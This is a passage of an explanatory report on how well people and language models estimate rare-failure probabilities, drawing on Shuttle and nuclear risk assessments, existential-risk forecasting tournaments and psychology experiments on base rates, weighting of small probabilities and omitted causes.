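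Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. With that knowledge included, the estimated risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have produced. The 1 in 12 figure is a model estimate, and one loss in 25 flights is too little data to confirm it. But if the comparison is roughly right, competent analysts who weren't trying to make the programme look safe would still have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five.

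The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today, according to collectSPACE, that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That is fair about the foam but less so about the overall risk, because Ullian's count of past rocket failures pointed to the right order of magnitude without identifying any causes. A base rate includes failures that nobody foresaw, which a list of known causes omits.

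### Building an estimate from event trees and fault trees

After Challenger, the National Research Council found that NASA relied too heavily on qualitative judgements of risk and recommended more use of probabilistic risk assessment, as GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) recounts. The nuclear industry already had a model for this work, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had then run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so his team calculated the probability of one from how likely the plant's parts were to fail.

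The analyst begins with an event tree, which starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. Every path through the tree is a possible accident. The probability of a path is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of each later branch, given what has already happened.

A fault tree supplies the branch probabilities. It starts from an unwanted event, such as "emergency cooling fails", and works backwards to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could produce it. If any one of several faults is enough to cause the event, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small. If several faults must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Records exist for individual pumps and valves, so the method can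 produce a figure for a system that has never failed as a whole.

Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that either of two pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000, and this sequence leads to a core melt once in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose that one pump failure in ten is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a flooded room or a repeated maintenance error, for example, disables both pumps. Both now fail about once in 1,000 attempts, so the melt is about ten times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

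Rasmussen's team traced thousands of paths in this way and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of about five. For the 100 American reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought it was unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the total.

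### What happened to the reactors

The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Calculating a rate from these accidents requires deciding what to count. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) collected competing counts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, written for the American regulator. The table gives the plain ratios for several of these counts, along with the count that Benjamin and colleagues use.

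| What the analyst counts | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's three reactors, among plants with similar containments | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| All core accidents at reactors ever connected to a grid, including early designs | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| A shorter list, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
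| American plants only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

Judging the 1975 estimate depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three melts. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt over the American operating record was 17%, so Three Mile Island alone is weak evidence against the estimate. The chance of three or more accidents worldwide was 4%. Counting each Fukushima reactor separately brings the total to five, and the chance of five independent melts was about 1 in 900. But the Fukushima melts were not independent, because one earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors. Fukushima should therefore count as one when testing the estimate against independent accidents, though it should count as three when measuring how often individual cores melt.

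Siu and colleagues reject all such pooling as a basis for regulation because it treats Soviet and American reactors as interchangeable and ignores decades of modifications. They surveyed recent plant-by-plant models, whose estimates range from 1 core damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to 1 in 10,000, with an average near 1 in 20,000. The average matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, since Rasmussen's team did not quantify the contributions of earthquakes and internal fires. The American record is consistent with the newer average, but it includes only one accident, so Siu and colleagues' 90% range for the American rate is wide, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

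Estimates also differ with the statistical method. One analyst in their survey computed the rate as of 1979, 1986 and 2011 and got similar results each time. By contrast, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* uses a model that gives more weight to recent years and finds that the 2011 accident raised the estimated risk for the next year tenfold.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the count. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the overall melt rate has been about four times the 1975 estimate, and that it was ten times the estimate over the first 4,000 reactor-years. They class only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. Three Mile Island became a melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the 1975 analysis of emergency cooling had left out. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions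 that no risk analysis then covered. Known risks alone produced one melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to what Rasmussen's team had calculated. Three accidents are too few for that agreement to be strong evidence, but they suggest that the 1975 estimate was wrong mostly because the analysis left out some causes of accidents.

### Omissions, shared causes and inputs

Later studies kept finding omissions. The *Reactor Safety Study* analysed the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant only cursorily, and detailed fire models came afterwards. A French study around 1990 showed that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as likely at low power or during shutdown as at full power, where analysts had concentrated. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that plant assessments covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel stored in pools nearby.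 The regulator has since widened its scope. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes an assessment of a two-reactor site that covers all hazards and all radioactive sources together.

NUREG-1150, the large expert study of five plants, re-examined two plants that its predecessor had covered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that analysts had since discovered a way for coolant pump seals to fail and had recognised dependencies between systems better than the first team had. At one plant, Surry, the seал failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. The overall risk estimate still fell, partly because the owners had connected the safety systems of the site's two reactors so that each could back up the other. For each plant, the 95th percentile was 10 to 100 times the 5th. NUREG-1150 also advised caution with any figure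 below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because events outside the analysis could easily outweigh it.

Optimistic inputs were mainly a problem at NASA. American aviation rules treat a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Shuttle engineers had found many cracked blades, but under a looser definition that counted only completely fractured blades, no engine had yet failed. Reactor analysts did better. Siu and colleagues report that the analysts' assumed failure rates for components broadly agreed with operating records. Where early studies relied on experts to judge how often accidents would begin, the estimates were too high. People can evidently estimate how often familiar faults occur without making a system look safer than it is. A language model that estimates component failure rates well would show the same skill, but noticing that the analysis omits a way the system could fail is a different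 skill.

Near misses can be used to look for branches missing from a risk model without waiting for a disaster. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that each near miss would have led to core damage, then adds these probabilities up. Dividing the sum by the years of operation gives a core damage rate based on many events rather than one or two. For American plants, the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level that supports current estimates below 1 in 10,000. The check is only partly independent, because the probabilities for the American events come from the regulator's own models. Of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010, 30% involved something that those models did not contain.

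### Forecasts of catastrophe

Researchers have no component records from which to estimate the risk of a deliberate pandemic or human extinction, so they ask people for forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast such risks over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 were experts. The tournament had four stages, and participants could earn rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

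The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports these results and says that few participants changed their minds. The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The form of the question may also matter, since members of the public gave far lower answers when asked for odds instead of percentages.

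Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In a follow-up project, he brought together 22 people who were worried or sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they had hardly converged. Learning the answer to the most useful question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

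By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, all on nearer-term topics such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. One was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%.

That miss alone is weak evidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had given each of 38 independent events a 2.3% probability, there would have been a 59% chance of at least one occurring. The result does favour the experts over the superforecasters, but only by a little under four to one, the ratio of their two probabilities.

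The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that results on three other AI benchmarks also exceeded expectations, which makes the Olympiad miss harder to dismiss. Superforecasters had given those outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If these three outcomes and the Olympiad result had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together, so the combination may have been nearly as likely as the Olympiad result alone. The four questions therefore show one shared error about the pace of AI. Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon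 dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But participants' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their beliefs about long-run risks, so it gives no reason to prefer either 1% or 6% as the probability of extinction.

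### The risk of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked about a danger closer to those in AI safety cases. In its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if they assumed that an AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar estimates.

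Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. The 0.3% estimate was therefore out of date almost immediately. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if the threshold is crossed at 1.5%, can consistently give at most a 20% chance of crossing it. The true risk now may not be 1.5%, because the experts may have imagined that a model with this ability would have others as well, and their estimates of the danger are as untested as their estimates of the timing were.

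They also thought precautions would help. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and guarded against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gets similar figures from a simple model of attackers acting alone, in which the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% under somewhat different assumptions. The two results are not fully independent, since this model also draws on expert judgement. Ruling out a constant risk of 1.5% a year by observation would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

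### Calibration at 5% and below

There is little direct evidence on how accurately people estimate small probabilities. One early check comes from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* grouped the forecasts of the site's better predictors on the first 48 questions to resolve by probability, then compared each group with the outcomes. The forecasts matched the outcomes well at the low end, where the bottom group covered probabilities from 1% to 5%. They matched less well at the high end, where events that users thought likely happened less often than predicted.

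The good result at the low end rests on less evidence than it seems to, because many of the predictions concerned the same questions. A thousand forecasts of one event can be checked against only one outcome. Even if all 48 questions had belonged in the bottom group, the expected number of events would have been about 0.5 at a true rate of 1% and 2.4 at a rate of 5%, so a result of one event would fit either rate. Selecting the better predictors after the fact also makes the result look better than it should.

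The Metaculus analysis has no group for forecasts below 1%. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in a comment on the tournament's announcement that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied", and the institute still listed methods for improving such forecasts as future work when it published its accuracy results. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Shuttle and reactor records allow a check on estimates far below 1%, but they contain only two lost spacecraft and a handful of damaged cores.

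## Experiments on probability judgement in people and language models

The Shuttle and reactor records show how far off some estimates were, but several causes contributed in each case. Psychologists separate such causes with vignettes, short invented problems in which they change one feature at a time. Researchers now give many of the same problems to language models. Four errors matter when estimating the probability of rare failures: neglecting base rates, giving small probabilities the wrong weight, overlooking causes that nobody has listed, and changing the answer when only the wording changes.

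### Base rates

Suppose a monitor checks the agent that does a million tasks a year, and one task in 10,000 includes a harmful action, such as deleting a customer's files. The monitor raises an alarm on 99% of the harmful tasks and on 1% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a task is harmful once the alarm has gone off:

P(harmful | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

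About 1% of the alarms are real. In a year the agent does 100 harmful tasks and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 99 of the harmful tasks and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Someone who answers "99%" shows base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common the event is. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated it in 1973. Their participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the chance that each was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and its average answer was 50%. The other group was told that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and its average answer was 55%. If 50% was right for the first pool,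 Bayes' rule gives 84% for the second.

Professional training doesn't remove the error. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. The correct answer is about 2%. Eleven people gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

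People do better on probability problems stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as "99 of 10,098 alarms". In experiments that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published in 1995, students solved 16% of problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in counts. McDowell and Jacobs pooled two decades of these studies in 2017 and found that counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, so most people still got the answer wrong.

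*Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) describes how people can also overlook how often the cue itself occurs, which in the monitoring example is how often the alarm goes off. An analyst who sees that nearly every harmful task triggered an alarm may take an alarm for strong evidence of harm, without dividing the number of those tasks by the total of 10,098 alarms. Shavit also notes a dispute about how general base-rate neglect is, since the usual demonstrations involve low base rates and later work covered a much wider range of problems. Rare failures have low base rates by definition, so in that respect they resemble the problems in the usual demonstrations.

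Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their vignette, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then revised it after being told that the man, or in other runs the woman, had performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers collected 420 sets of answers from each model and compared each revised estimate with the one Bayes' rule gave from the model's own figures. Both models' revised estimates were close to those values, about as close as those of 294 people in an earlier experiment.

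In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurse ever operates, surgery proves that the person is a doctor regardless of the base rate, so the task hardly tested whether the models would use that rate. Claude's answers also depended on the order of the questions. All 210 of its revised estimates were 100% when it estimated the shares first, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last, which is inconsistent with the 0% it then gave. A zero is even more harmful as the starting estimate for a rare failure, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that estimate, so no later evidence can raise the result.

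The "hypocrisy" in the title is that the models condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned from the same base rates. People also condemned that person, but less strongly. The vignette involves a gender stereotype, so the result may not carry over to pumps or software. Still, it suggests that a model's own calculations are a poor guide to how it would review someone else's.

Older and smaller models did worse on problems of this kind. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked several generations of models ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Telling a model to think like a rational investor modestly improved its answers.

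Warning a language model about bias can make its answers less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on problems that included base rates and anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Features meant to cause bias shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Prompts meant to reduce the bias lowered accuracy on these problems by 4.4%. The answer scale had 11 options from 0% to 100%, so the experiment could detect errors of several percentage points but not the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

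### Choosing a reference class

Textbook problems include the base rate, but in a real assessment the analyst must first choose a reference class, which means deciding which past cases the system resembles. For example, the reactor accident rate differed about eightfold depending on which plants and events the analyst counted.

The same difficulty arises with AI agents. Suppose all comparable agents have completed 10 million tasks with three serious incidents, a rate of about 1 in 3.3 million. Two of the three happened among the 100,000 tasks in which an agent could make payments, a rate of 1 in 50,000. The agent under review can make payments and has completed 30,000 tasks without an incident. By the rule of three, that record shows only that its rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

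Bayes' rule does not determine which of these figures to use. The broad class has the most data but consists largely of agents that cannot move money. The class of agents with payment access is a closer match, though its rate is based on two incidents. The agent's own record is the closest match but contains no incidents. An assessor has to judge which differences affect the risk, and that judgement can change the estimate by a factor of more than 60. A language model can choose a class without mentioning it, so a reviewer should ask it for estimates under several classes and the reasons for its choice.

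### Too much or too little weight on rare events

People can also make the opposite error to tail neglect and give rare events too much weight. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky offered 72 people a choice between a sure loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options lose 5 on average, yet 83% chose the sure loss. When the same amounts were gains, 72% chose the gamble. In both cases, most people acted as if the 1 in 1,000 chance were larger than it is.

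Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, describes this pattern with a decision weight, which replaces the stated probability p in the choice. The standard formula from 1992 is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A modest change in γ can have a large effect on the weight of a small probability. When γ is 0.8, a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of about 1 in 1,600, which overstates it about sixfold. When γ is 1.2, the weight is about 1 in 63,000, which understates it about sixfold.

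People tend to give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn the odds from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed this in 2004 with a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among participants who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes by pressing buttons. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap, and small samples explain part of it. Participants typically drew about 15 outcomes across the two options, and anyone who drew seven from the gamble had a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

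The error persists when people see many outcomes, so small samples cannot fully explain it. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two language models choose between two options over 100 rounds, and after each round showed them what both options had paid. In two of the tasks, one option always paid nothing and the other was a gamble with a rare large outcome. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble. The ranges for the models cover two ways of showing them the earlier rounds.

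| | 90% chance of gaining 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of gaining 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per round | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74–85% | 14–16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82–90% | 33–49% |

People and models both behaved as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, the models more strongly in most cases. The models reacted sharply in the round after a rare loss and had almost returned to their earlier behaviour one round later. People's sensitivity to the loss was lowest three rounds after it and then grew again. An agent that learned from incidents as these models did would be careful only briefly after a near miss. However, the mistakes had small consequences in this experiment, since the options differed by only 0.1 per round.

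*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 language models and 360 people chose between gambles when the odds were described and when they were shown as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reasoning models, which receive training in mathematical reasoning, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. For the leading ones, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation with a perfectly rational chooser was between 0.86 and 1. It was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. For people it was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from that standard. Conversational models changed their choices drastically when the odds came as a list of outcomes, while the leading reasoning models changed theirs only moderately. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually made choices more rational, but asking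 for a longer mathematical one often undid some of the gain.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. With described odds, γ was between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of the seven leading models and 0.79 for people, so both mildly overweighted small probabilities. GPT-4.1 was the exception at 2.17, but the fitted theory predicted its choices poorly. With lists of outcomes, γ was almost exactly 1 for the reasoning models. It was between 0.72 and 0.82 for three of the four conversational models, so these three still overweighted rare outcomes, whereas the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment underweighted them. Ge and colleagues asked for a single choice from a complete list, while Horowitz and Plonsky asked for a hundred choices in sequence, which gives the latest outcome more influence.

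These fitted values are fragile. An alternative version of the model that fit people's choices about as well put their γ at 0.13 instead of 0.79. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) finds that the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B do not fit prospect theory at all. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, which is too few to justify extrapolating their γ to a risk of 1 in a billion.

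Other tests have found errors in opposite directions. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) recounts that GPT-3 overweighted small probabilities as people do, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo showed weaker biases. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that five models underweighted unlikely outcomes in a gambling task and distorted probabilities more than people did.

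A model's estimates of rare failures could plausibly be too high or too low. Writers describe unusual events far more often than ordinary ones, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this leads models trained on text to rate unlikely events as more likely than they are. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage makes an estimate too low when it turns a small risk into zero. A reviewer therefore cannot correct a model's estimates by always raising or always lowering them.

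Choices are also indirect evidence about probability estimates. Someone who pays 5 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 may know the odds and simply dislike large losses. Bini and colleagues found that as language models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about beliefs became more rational, while their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's. If a safety case needs a probability from a model, its developers should ask for one directly rather than infer it from the model's advice on whether to deploy a system.

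### Causes missing from the list

The 1975 reactor study underestimated the risk of a core melt mostly because it left out some causes. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed participants a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, plus a final branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch.

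People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those branches, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there. Professional mechanics made the same mistake.

Suppose an analyst knows how often the listed causes occur and scales that rate up to allow for the rest. If the listed causes make up 86% of failures, as the second group believed, the total is 1.16 times the listed rate. If they make up 53%, as the first group's answers imply, it is 1.88 times the listed rate. The shorter tree would thus lower the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. This factor only compares two groups' opinions, since the full tree may have omitted causes too. The error is larger if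 the analyst adds up the listed branches without allowing for other causes.

Tversky and Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory. As *The importance of probability interference in social science* (2007) quotes them, the judged probability of an event "depends on the explicitness of its description". In the theory, people compare the support, or strength of evidence, for a hypothesis A with the support for its alternative B:

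P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis A brings more evidence to mind and so tends to raise its support, s(A). In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States have natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The effect also appears in professionals, including option traders.

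Random error offers a rival explanation. In the model of *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people estimate a probability by recalling examples and sometimes misread one. If they misread each example with probability d, an event whose true probability is p receives an average estimate of

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d = p + d × (1 − 2p)

The errors cancel for an event and its opposite, so the two estimates add up to 1, as people's estimates do on average. When someone divides an event into n parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole. If d is 1%, an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 gets an average estimate of about 1%, almost all of it noise. Dividing the event into ten parts raises the total to about 10%.

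More detail can lower an estimate as well as raise it. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses later experiments by Sloman and colleagues in which people judged an event less likely when unusual examples of it were listed, a result that support theory cannot explain. It also describes a tendency to start by dividing probability equally among the listed options, so an analyst's choice of categories affects the result before anyone considers evidence.

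Language models reproduce only some of these patterns. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. They asked separately about each of three labels for 160 items. Exactly one label was correct for each item, so the three probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14, an excess that support theory would predict for people, but Qwen showed no such excess. Neither model gave an event a higher probability when the question spelled out its parts. An analyst who adds up a model's estimates for separate causes may therefore get too high a total from one model but not from another, even for the same list of causes.

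Tests of whether models notice missing causes are less developed. In an early example from *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Microsoft Copilot drew a fault tree for a system that needs at least two of its three components, A, B and C, to work. The system fails if any two components fail, but Copilot left out the case where B and C fail. If each component fails independently once in 100 attempts, the system fails about 3 times in 10,000, while Copilot's tree gives about 2 in 10,000. An engineer can catch this omission by logic alone, but logic alone won't reveal a cause that nobody has mentioned.

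*JFTA-Bench* (2026) gives models a finished fault tree and tests whether they can follow it to locate a malfunction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Errors included misreading the tree's structure and proposing the wrong repair. Because the tree is supplied, the benchmark doesn't test whether models can spot a missing branch.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is closer to the problem. It has models carry out a standard hazard analysis, a search for the ways in which each control action in a system could become unsafe. Across three hardware systems, models from five vendors differed more than threefold in thoroughness. In another analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 15 hazards and filled all 156 slots for unsafe actions, each linked to a hazard and a safety requirement. This full coverage is partly automatic, because the software creates the slots and derives the requirements. It shows that every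 listed hazard has been dealt with, but the list of 15 may still be incomplete.

None of these tests repeats the 1978 design, although doing so would be straightforward. A researcher could remove branches from a well-established fault tree, ask a model for the probability of "all other causes" and compare its answer with the missing branches' share. The tree would have to be unpublished, since a model that had learned the original could restore the branches.

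### Wording and response format

The response format can affect a probability estimate, and a public survey linked to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced an extreme example (the tournament's main results are in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" instead, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

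As well as changing the format, the follow-up showed people ten examples of known probabilities before they answered, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). These examples may have drawn answers towards large values of X, just as a percentage scale may draw them towards numbers between 1 and 99. Showing the same examples in both formats would better isolate the effect of the format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This prediction is reasonable, but the survey did not test it.

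The survey shows that many respondents had no stable estimate, but it does not show which answer was closer to the truth. If a model's estimate changed by even a thousandth of that factor when a developer switched from percentages to odds, it would be of little use for a target of 1 in 10,000.

Some response formats cannot express a small risk. Li and colleagues cite work by Rafe and Das showing that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never reached 0 in 2.4 million answers. The lowest risk it reports is therefore 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a year for the agent. Models that answer in text can write any number, but they tend to give round ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and is usually a multiple of 5.

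Jhang also tested a way to reduce extreme answers. The model gives five candidate probabilities with weights instead of a single probability, and the researcher takes the weighted average. This reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. In most of them it also made the estimates respond less to new information. The problems have no correct numerical answer, so it is unclear whether the averages are more accurate. For rare failures, a single high candidate can largely determine the average. If five candidates have equal weight, and four are 1 in 10,000 and one is 1%, the average is about 1 in 480.

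Jhang's experiment was designed mainly to compare two ways of presenting the same new fact to a model, as something it had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of the 15 set-ups, the reported version moved the model's estimate 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is sensible, but in several set-ups the reported version also made models more likely to move their estimates in the wrong direction, which doubt about the source cannot justify. A developer who describes an incident to a model should therefore keep the wording the same across comparisons.

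A simpler test is whether the probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false add up to 1, as they must. Jev missed that total by 0.064 on average. Qwen missed it by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues calculated them from how likely the model was to produce "yes" or "no" as its next word. By that last measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Newer or larger models may do better, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

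The order of the options can affect a model's choice even when the prompt states the odds. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two options, and Llama 3.1 8B the second, regardless of how likely each was. In Huang and colleagues' opinion questions, three models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. A developer can detect this bias by asking again with the options reversed.

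Putting probabilities into words adds another source of error. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military planners told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people did. If an expert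 writes that a failure is "unlikely" and a model converts the word into a number, the number may be higher than the expert intended.

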